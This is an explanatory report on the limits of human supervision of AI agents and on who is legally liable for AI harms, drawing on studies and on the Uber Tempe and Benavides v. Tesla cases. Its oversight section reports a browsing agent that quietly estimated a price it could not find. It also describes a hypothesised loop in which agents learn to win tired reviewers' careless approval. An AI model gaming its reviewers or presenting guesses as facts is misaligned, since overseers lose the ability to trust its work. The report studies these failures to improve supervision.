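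In effect, supervisors move from approving the agent's actions to monitoring it, with the power to stop it. However, neither figure measures the share of errors that supervisors catch. More interruptions could mean better supervision or more problems, and 17% of the interruptions happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found similar interruption rates of 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Users objected far more often once the agent had finished, after about 46% of their prompts. A correction at that stage can still improve the code, but it comes too late to stop a harmful command.

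The same study suggests that code has fewer security flaws when a developer helps write it. When the agent wrote all the code, it introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as people did when they wrote alone, and 3.2 times as many as people and the agent did when they wrote together. These were different people on different projects, so supervision may not explain the whole gap.

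Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. In the model, a reviewer judges perfectly until the number of reviews, ℓ, reaches a capacity *C*. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 60% reliable after 45 reviews and 20% reliable after 65. Turan simulated this reviewer on 125 sample actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. When the reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions and so was less tired when the dangerous ones arrived.

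No people took part, and the result follows from the fatigue curve the model assumes. Anthropic's testers did get worse as the requests mounted up, which supports the curve's general shape. But they caught only 17% of the dangerous commands even early on, so the model is much too generous in assuming that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Sending people fewer requests may help, but it would not by itself make them good at judging the ones that remain.

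### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. An agent produces more plans, commands and text than anyone can read, so approval becomes routine. Users hand over more of the thinking, lose practice, and become less able to judge the agent's work. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever a tired person will accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

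Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. Attention falls during long periods of monitoring, and in Anthropic's experiment the catch rate fell by more than two-thirds as approval requests accumulated. But these declines occur within a session, and a night's sleep might reverse them.

Lasting loss of skill is plausible but much less certain. The Polish colonoscopy study is the closest measurement, but it followed doctors using a detection aid, not people supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay differs from checking one. For developers, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In an interview by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, a regular AI user described their coding skills as "getting rusty". None of these studies tested the same developers without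 AI before and after months of supervising agents, which is needed to measure the effect.

Some results even suggest that supervisors can get better at catching errors. After the first three tasks in the silent-defect experiment, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They did no more checking, but more of them recognised a defect when they saw evidence of it. Practice with the interface may explain part of the gain. Still, quick feedback may teach supervisors something they would not learn from repeatedly approving an AI's work.

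Mitchell and colleagues hypothesise a potential feedback loop in which training makes agents better at winning careless approval. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The distinction is fair, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

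### Fewer decisions and better evidence

The best-supported remedy is to ask supervisors for fewer approvals and choose more carefully which decisions need one, although the studies here did not randomly assign people to see many or few requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A plan gives users a meaningful choice while changing course still takes little work.

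Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent keeps to it, so the agent should ask for approval again when it departs from the plan or reaches a dangerous step. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous. Like any selective review, this method depends on the software detecting those moments.

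Experimental evidence also supports asking people to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people. It compared ordinary AI advice accompanied by explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before the advice appeared. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a company that follows user satisfaction may remove them.

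Judging the task before seeing the AI's answer takes extra time, because the supervisor repeats part of the work. This is more practical for a radiologist who can read a mammogram in a minute or so than for a developer who would have to write a whole program to compare with the agent's. But the developer could list beforehand the cases the program must handle, such as a charge followed by an equal refund. That would address the most common failure in the silent-defect experiment, which was running checks without asking what could be wrong.

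Better interfaces have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web. One task in the first study was to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those users noticed.

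The second study compared ways of presenting the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized this 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because each design was tested on different tasks. Several participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

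For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. An interface can therefore make supervision feel better without helping people catch more errors, so deployers should test it against known errors before relying on it.

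Evidence about the particular thing that could go wrong seems to help. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny. This may be because more careful people are more likely to inspect diffs. But developers who can see the affected files at least have something to check, while those who see only a request for permission mostly have to guess.

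Reversible actions give a supervisor more time to notice errors, though they don't make errors easier to notice. If an agent works on a copy of a database, the developer can inspect the result before it replaces the original. If the agent deletes the original and a backup exists, the developer can limit the damage. Neither a copy nor a backup helps once a password or a patient's record has reached an outsider. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would justify greater autonomy, more than half of the answers were requests for agents with firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo those actions. The survey did not measure how much harm such features prevent.

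### Tests, breaks and the power to refuse

A deployer can measure how often a supervisor catches the AI's errors by planting known errors among its outputs. Ordinary work seldom reveals this rate because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones and there are enough of them. If a doctor catches 50 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%, but if the doctor catches 10 of 20, it could be between about 30% and 70%.

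Planted errors might also keep people alert by making errors less rare. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that people missed fewer targets when given short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback. They also found that rarity mainly makes people more willing to answer "nothing there", and does not make them worse at telling targets from other objects. Reversing this shift will tend to produce more false alarms, so a clinic that plants errors should also track the false override rate.

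The effect of a single surprise may wear off quickly. In the silent-defect experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is at most weak evidence that regular tests would work better than occasional ones.

Mackworth's experiment gives good reason to use rotation and breaks, at least for continuous watching. For approvals, the number a supervisor has already given may matter more than the hours worked, so a limit on decisions per shift might be better than a fixed break. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that supervisors regularly do the task without AI to preserve their skill. This follows from Bainbridge's argument, but none of these studies tested it. Patients also get unaided care while doctors practise, and that care may be less safe.

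Supervisors also need enough time. In the silent-defect experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time went on the repair itself, so the figures do not show that five more minutes would have led people to fix the defect in the other tasks. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the amount of code that agents produce.

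Authority to refuse has the least experimental evidence behind it, but the reasoning is straightforward. A doctor who notices a dangerous renewal but cannot hold it does not protect the patient. In practice, the same is true if the clinic pays by the number of renewals approved. Mitchell and colleagues suggest removing such targets and choosing a supervisor who does not benefit when the AI's output is approved.

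### Signs of good supervision

A record of approvals doesn't show whether the supervisor checked each action before approving it. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness either, since 97% of an agent's commands may well be safe. A court or regulator would need records that many deployers do not yet keep to assess the quality of supervision. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

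Such records also monitor employees, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use them to judge performance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. Review time is especially easy to inflate by leaving a window open. With that caution, a court or regulator could ask for:

- the catch rate on realistic planted errors, with dangerous errors counted separately and the number of tests stated
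- the false override rate on outputs known to be correct
- how both rates change with the length of a shift and the number of approvals already given
- the time spent on each review, compared with the amount and difficulty of the material, and what the supervisor opened before approving
- how often the supervisor refused an action, and whether the refusal stopped it in time
- the supervisor's recent results on the same task without AI

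## Who is liable today when a person was supervising the AI?

A court usually asks whether the supervisor took reasonable care on the occasion when someone was hurt, rather than what share of the AI's errors the supervisor catches overall. It also asks whether anyone else, such as an employer or the developer, must also pay.

### What a reasonable supervisor would have done

Negligence law compares the supervisor with a reasonable person in the same role and makes little allowance for personal weakness. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver, although her instructor knew she was a beginner. By the same reasoning, a doctor who carelessly approves a prescription renewal cannot excuse the mistake by saying that it was the 200th approval of the day or that the software is usually right. A court would ask what a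 competent doctor would have checked before approving the renewal, and whether that check would have revealed the danger.

How much checking is reasonable depends partly on its cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand treated a missing precaution as negligent if its burden, *B*, was smaller than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

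*B* < *PL*

For a supervisor, *P* is the chance that a check would prevent an injury, or the share of outputs that are dangerous multiplied by the share of those the supervisor would catch. Suppose opening the patient's record takes $3 of the doctor's time, one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful look catches half of those, and the average injury costs $40,000. Each check then prevents $20 of expected harm, so skipping it is negligent. If better software made only one renewal in 100,000 dangerous, each check would prevent 20 cents of harm, and skipping it would no longer be negligent under the formula. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and professional rules may require the check anyway, but the formula shows how a supervisor's duty could shrink as the AI improves.

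The patient must also prove that a careful check would probably have prevented the injury. Experiments could therefore help a careless doctor if they show that even careful doctors overlook most errors of the kind involved, because opening the record would then probably have changed nothing. The same evidence would hurt a clinic that had presented the doctor's approval as its main safeguard.

The patient can hold the clinic vicariously liable for a doctor it employs, and can also sue the clinic for its own carelessness, such as allowing only 20 seconds per renewal. The second claim matters in American hospitals, where many doctors are independent contractors and vicarious liability may not apply. A person supervising a privately owned car is usually not working for an employer, so anyone injured has to pursue the driver, the driver's insurer or the manufacturer.

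### The Tempe crash

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit her at roughly 40 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, a test driver for Uber, was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported on the crash in 2019. The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but waited another second before acting, because Uber had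 added a delay to prevent needless braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, and relied on Vasquez to brake in an emergency.

Vasquez was looking down. A television programme was streaming on her phone, though her lawyers later said she was only listening to it and was reading work messages on another device. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and its managers rarely reviewed the video that would have shown drivers using their phones.

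In 2019 the prosecutor who reviewed Uber's part in the crash found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez in 2020 for negligent homicide, which requires a gross departure from reasonable care. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Although only the supervisor was convicted, Uber compensated the family. It settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, for an undisclosed sum, so no court decided whether the company had been negligent or how to divide the fault. Uber would have struggled to avoid paying whatever a jury concluded about the software, because it was liable for careless driving by its own employees.

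### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A civil jury divided the fault between a supervisor and a developer in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) contains the agreed facts. In that order, Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims the jury would hear.

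On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited its speed to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

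McGee admitted that he had not been looking. He also accepted that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at 62 mph. He acknowledged knowing that the car would not stop for signs or traffic lights. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had shut itself off 23 times because he was not paying attention. To turn it back on, he often pulled over and shifted into park and back into drive. Autopilot had already shut off once on the trip that ended in the crash.

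The evidence against Tesla concerned what the car let the driver do. It had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not brake or sound an alarm. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking. The owner's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla allowed drivers to use it on roads like this one. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that manufacturers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and the victims' side pointed out that General Motors already did so. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted that by the next year at the latest "having a human intervene will decrease safety".

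Judge Bloom dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented Autopilot, because the victims themselves had never relied on anything the company said. She let the jury decide two strict liability claims, one that the design was defective and one that the warnings were inadequate.

Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash. The judge replied that an injury can have several legal causes, and that a jury could accept expert evidence that Autopilot's design had made drivers, including McGee, complacent. Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn of a danger as obvious as driving without looking. The judge considered the relevant danger to be relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, and thought reasonable people could disagree about whether that danger was obvious.

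Tesla had blamed the driver in earlier cases, sometimes successfully. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. In McGee's case, the jury in August 2025 put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

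### How the award reached $243 million

The jury first valued the victims' losses without regard to who had caused them. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reports that the jury awarded $59 million for the suffering of Benavides Leon's parents and valued Angulo's losses at $70 million. Florida law generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed 33% of the $129 million total.

| | Jury's valuation | Tesla owes |
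|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| All compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.57 million |

McGee's 67% share comes to about $86.4 million, but he had already settled for an undisclosed sum and was not a defendant. Few private drivers could pay close to that much, so leaving aside punitive damages, the victims have probably recovered much less than the jury thought they had lost.

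If McGee had been the injured person suing Tesla, the same division of fault might have left him with nothing. Most states bar or limit claims by people who bear most of the blame for their own injuries. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that the people killed in Autopilot crashes have mostly been the drivers, so a bystander's claim is unusually strong. In a state that bars claims by people mostly at fault, the developer of the same defective system could pay a third of a bystander's losses but none of the supervisor's.

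Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, so the jury did not split them between Tesla and McGee. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and in car-defect cases its courts look for a reckless disregard for life comparable to manslaughter. Judge Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because there was evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, and chose not to.

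### Tesla's challenge and the appeal

After the verdict, Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn it, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that Autopilot met industry standards, and that McGee had ignored its warnings and overridden its safety features. It also said that evidence about Musk's predictions, other crashes and its handling of the car's data had prejudiced the jury. Tesla argued that holding it liable would discourage manufacturers from adding safety features that a few reckless drivers might misuse.

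The claim about 2019 cars answers only the complaint that the car should have braked for a vehicle parked off the road. The victims also said that Autopilot should not have worked on that road at all, and at least one competitor already restricted its system in this way. Tesla's argument about causation is stronger. The victims' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even with Autopilot off, and one of them knew of no study showing that Tesla drivers do this more often than others. Still, a driver who has to steer has more reason to look up, and the jury was entitled to think that this would have prevented the crash.

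Judge Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there.

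Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, stresses the tension between strict liability, which requires no fault, and punitive damages, which require very serious fault. The jury made no detailed findings about Tesla's state of mind. The group also cites *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Judge Bloom had already ruled that *Banner* was different because its record lacked evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it.

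Much of the money depends on how Florida's cap on punitive damages, normally three times compensatory damages, is applied. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), Judge Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would allow up to $387 million in punitive damages. The Chamber argues that only Tesla's $42.57 million share counts, which would limit punitive damages to $127.71 million and the total to about $170 million. It also argues that the US Constitution may allow no more than a one-to-one ratio, which would reduce the total to about $85 million. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict reversed or the punitive award cut to three times Tesla's share.

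If Tesla wins only on the cap, it would still pay far more than its 33% share of the victims' losses. If it wins on causation or on the definition of a defect, developers of supervised systems across the region could much more easily blame an inattentive supervisor. Until the appeals court rules, the verdict binds only the parties, although it may well influence settlements.

### Doctors who follow or reject an AI's advice

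Doctors have even less case law to go on. Mello and Guha searched American court decisions for *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024) and found only 51 about physical injuries linked to software, most of which involved conventional programs rather than modern AI. Lawyers therefore have to reason from general rules about medical negligence.

Those rules hold a doctor to the standard of care, meaning the treatment competent doctors would give in the circumstances. In England, under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that this opinion must be logically defensible. American states vary, but many also rely heavily on professional custom, which expert witnesses describe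 to the jury.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) apply the standard to AI in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a doctor's risk of liability depends much more on whether the treatment was standard than on whether the AI was right. The table covers the four ways a patient could be harmed.

| The AI recommends | The doctor | Why the patient is harmed | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
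|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows the advice | Standard care was wrong for this patient | No |
| Standard care | Rejects the advice | Standard care would have worked | Yes |
| Unusual care | Follows the advice | The unusual care was wrong | Yes |
| Unusual care | Rejects the advice | The unusual care would have worked | No |

Suppose an AI recommends an unusually high dose of a drug. A doctor who gives the usual dose instead is probably safe from liability, even if the AI was right and the patient does worse. A doctor who gives the higher dose risks personal liability if the AI was wrong. Price and colleagues conclude that doctors are safest legally when they use AI to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. This makes the AI least useful when its recommendation is better than the doctor's own judgment.

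The standard of care can change. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court found tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them. A patient might one day argue similarly that a hospital was negligent not to use an AI that reliably found cancers its doctors missed. Courts give more weight to custom in medicine than to custom among tugboat owners, so this argument will probably succeed only once many hospitals use such a system or professional guidelines recommend it.

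A doctor who follows an AI's advice is still responsible for the decision. If a competent doctor would have noticed that the recommended drug was dangerous for this patient, approving it is negligent, just as accepting an obviously wrong laboratory result would be. If no competent doctor could have found the error, the doctor probably met the standard of care, and the patient would have to sue the hospital or the developer.

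### The learned intermediary doctrine

A developer sued by a patient may invoke the learned intermediary doctrine, a defence that American courts created for prescription drugs. Under this doctrine, a manufacturer can fulfil its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. The doctor knows both the product and the patient, so the doctor's judgement of whether the benefits are worth the risks is a better guide for the patient than a printed leaflet.

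The developer of the renewal software could make the same argument. If it had told the clinic's doctors that the software could not see prescriptions from other clinics, it would say the doctors should have asked about those medicines. The patient's claim would then be mainly against the doctor who did not ask.

The doctrine protects the developer only if the warning was good enough. A doctor would learn very little about which renewals to check from a general statement that the software "may make mistakes." The doctrine mainly concerns warnings, so a patient could still claim that the design itself was defective.

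It is uncertain whether courts will extend the learned intermediary doctrine to AI. They would first have to treat the software as a product, or something close to one. The justification is also weaker than for drugs, because a doctor can learn a drug's known side effects but often cannot tell why an AI made a particular recommendation. A doctor who sees only a finished prescription and an approval button may not be much of an intermediary.

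### How mock jurors judge disagreement with an AI

Because real verdicts are rare, researchers have asked the public to judge hypothetical cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave about 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor received AI advice, accepted or rejected it, and harmed the patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not protect doctors in the same way. Participants seem to have given some weight to the AI's advice as well as to professional custom, which is not quite what the legal analysis would predict.

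*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,334 American adults to imagine themselves as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer. In different versions of the case, there was no AI, the AI had also missed the abnormality, or the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

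In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% when there was no AI and 50% when the AI had missed it too. In the lung-cancer case, the figures were about 79%, 65% and 64%. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but people judged it more harshly when the AI had caught the problem. They were not clearly more lenient when the AI had missed it than when there was no AI.

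Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. Some participants learned that half of the abnormalities the AI flagged were false alarms. In the brain-bleed case, this reduced the share siding with the patient from 73% to about 49%. The effect was much smaller in the lung-cancer case. A hospital's records of how often its AI raises false alarms may therefore help its doctors' defence, as may a radiologist's written reason for overruling the AI.

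These participants read short descriptions alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, any of which could change the result. But if radiologists come to expect such verdicts, some will order a further test whenever the AI flags something, so that they don't have to explain later why they disagreed with it. They would then catch fewer of the AI's false alarms, and healthy patients would undergo more tests.

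### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a supervisor a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone is built to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes although the control room had given them confusing information.

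The Tempe crash fits this description fairly well. Uber chose the software, disabled the Volvo's emergency braking, removed the second crew member and failed to check whether its drivers were watching the road. Vasquez controlled none of that, but was the only one prosecuted. The job also required long, uneventful monitoring, which people are known to do badly.

The fit is not perfect, because Vasquez had a working brake pedal and, according to the NTSB, probably enough time to use it. Vasquez alone took the criminal blame, but Uber also faced consequences. It compensated Herzberg's family and suspended its road tests for months, and the NTSB criticised it publicly.

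*Benavides* is a much weaker example of a moral crumple zone. McGee chose the car, the road and the speed, and kept restarting a system that had shut off because of his inattention. He had more control than Vasquez and misused it more plainly. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, but the jury still held the company partly responsible and ordered it to pay $242.57 million. If that defence had succeeded, McGee would have been a moral crumple zone, at least for any share of the fault that belonged to the design.

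Defenders of supervisor liability reply that people who accept control should be held responsible for misusing it. A test driver is paid to watch the road, and a car owner who switches on Autopilot agrees to stay attentive. If supervisors knew that the developer would always take the blame, some would watch even less carefully. Both drivers also did things that ordinary caution would have ruled out, and leaving a phone alone doesn't take exceptional concentration.

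This reply is good when the supervisor had real control and gave it up, but much less persuasive when the supervisor was trying to pay attention and had a lapse that most people would have had after an hour of uneventful watching. People can accept a job that they are not able to do, and a doctor who must approve a renewal every 20 seconds is responsible for the outcome but has little power over it. A civil court can also blame the supervisor without excusing everyone else. Comparative fault lets it hold the driver liable for looking away and the developer liable for a design that made this more likely, as the *Benavides* jury did. In Tempe, the prosecution could decide only whether Vasquez had committed a crime, and because of the settlement, no jury weighed Vasquez's conduct against Uber's.

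## Who is liable today when a task was fully delegated to AI?

If nobody could have stopped an AI's action in time, the victim has to sue someone who built the system, sold it or decided to let it run alone, rather than a careless driver or doctor. Few such cases have reached court, and only a few statutes deal with AI that acts unsupervised, so lawyers mostly have to predict how judges would apply general rules.

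### What English courts would probably do

The most detailed attempt at this prediction is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement on English law. The statement does not bind judges, but Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind it, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that judges have often cited the taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets.

The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), a court would consider the system's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and how much someone supervised it or should have.

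Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places the passage in the taskforce's discussion of causation. The passage concerns whether a careless company would escape liability because the AI itself acted. Although it sounds close to strict liability, in most cases the victim must still prove that the company was careless.

A careless person can escape liability if someone else's independent act was the real cause of the harm. Lawyers call this breaking the chain of causation. In the taskforce's example, a knife manufacturer is generally not liable when a criminal stabs someone, because the criminal chose to do it. A developer whose software renewed a dangerous prescription might similarly argue that the software's "choice" broke the chain.

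The taskforce expects courts to resist the argument that an AI's new behaviour breaks the chain of causation. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that the draft compared such behaviour with an extreme natural event, which can sometimes break the chain. But judges prefer to find a legal person liable, and the victim of an AI may have nobody else to hold responsible, unlike the victim of a stabbing, who can hold the criminal responsible.

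An older English case, *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), also gives a reason to reject the argument. The police had a duty to protect a prisoner from suicide, so they could not treat the suicide as an intervening act. By analogy, a clinic that has to guard against dangerous renewals could hardly treat one as an intervening act.

The exception for unforeseeable acts could matter more for general-purpose agents than for prescription software. For example, an agent told to cut a company's costs might do so in a way that no reasonable programmer would have predicted. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the taskforce's view that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable without developing the existing rules.

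The makers of general-purpose models are also harder to sue than the companies that build specific products with them. A developer of software for reading scans may owe patients a duty of care if it should have known that radiologists would struggle to notice its errors. The company that supplied the underlying model probably owes no duty over uses it could not foresee. A&O Shearman calls the application developer the "squeezed middle" because it may be liable to customers but unable to recover the money from its own supplier.

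### Why nobody is vicariously liable for software

Software is not a legal person and owes no duties, so it cannot commit a wrong for which an employer could be vicariously liable. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes an alternative, the non-delegable duty, which the taskforce added to its final statement. An organisation that owes someone this duty, as a hospital does its patients, remains responsible for their safety even when it gives the work to someone else.

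If an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool and a fault in it harms a patient, the trust could therefore be liable even if it took all reasonable steps. The trust could then ask a court to make the developer contribute. This would give patients back much of what they lose when software replaces an employed doctor.

Liability is less clear if neither the organisation nor the developer was careless. In *New tech, old law part 2*, Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) trace the non-delegable duty to *Woodland v Essex County Council*, a 2013 Supreme Court case in which the organisation answers for its contractor's negligence. On that reading, a patient would still need to show that someone in the supply chain was negligent. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin also point out that non-delegable duties are rare, so most businesses that delegate work to AI will not owe one.

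### When the victim recovers nothing

Suppose a patient renews a prescription through an app, with no hospital involved, and a software error causes a dangerous renewal. The developer promised no particular accuracy and tested the app properly, but reasonable testing would have missed the error. Britain's strict product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, probably does not cover software unless it is part of a physical product. If it does not cover the app, the patient would get nothing, because when nobody is at fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", in the taskforce's words. If the same software ran inside an insulin pump, the patient could claim for a defective product without proving carelessness.

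The Law Commission is reviewing whether the 1987 Act should cover pure software. According to HSF Kramer's account of the draft, a consultation was planned for the second half of 2026.

Even when the defendant was careless, a patient may be unable to prove what went wrong. The taskforce thinks courts could help by drawing inferences against a company that failed to keep records. It also points to cases in which several wrongdoers contributed to one injury and the victim had to show only that each made a material contribution. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin give the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI, that carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river. Together the discharges push pollution over a harmful threshold, and neither business could avoid liability by blaming the other.

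These approaches help with proof, but they still apply only if somebody was careless. APIL, an association of injury lawyers, asked the taskforce for more guidance on cases with no obvious human fault, such as when flawed training data or an unpredictable AI decision causes the harm.

Purely financial losses are even harder to recover. The victim usually needs a contract, or a relationship in which the defendant took responsibility for protecting the victim's finances.

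### Laws written for AI that acts alone

Legislators have dealt with some of these problems by statute, most thoroughly for driving.

| Law | Who pays or answers for the harm | Must the victim prove carelessness? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Acts of 2018 and 2024 | The insurer first, which can then claim from whoever was at fault | No | Only to cars the government accepts as self-driving |
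| Germany's road traffic law, as amended in 2021 | The vehicle's keeper and the keeper's insurer | No | Now |
| California's AB 316 | Anyone liable under other laws | Usually | Since 1 January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, including a software developer | No, but the product must be defective | To products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself. An injured pedestrian does not have to work out whether a sensor, a software update or a missed repair was to blame. After paying, the insurer pursues the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. It can reduce the payment if the pedestrian was partly at fault.

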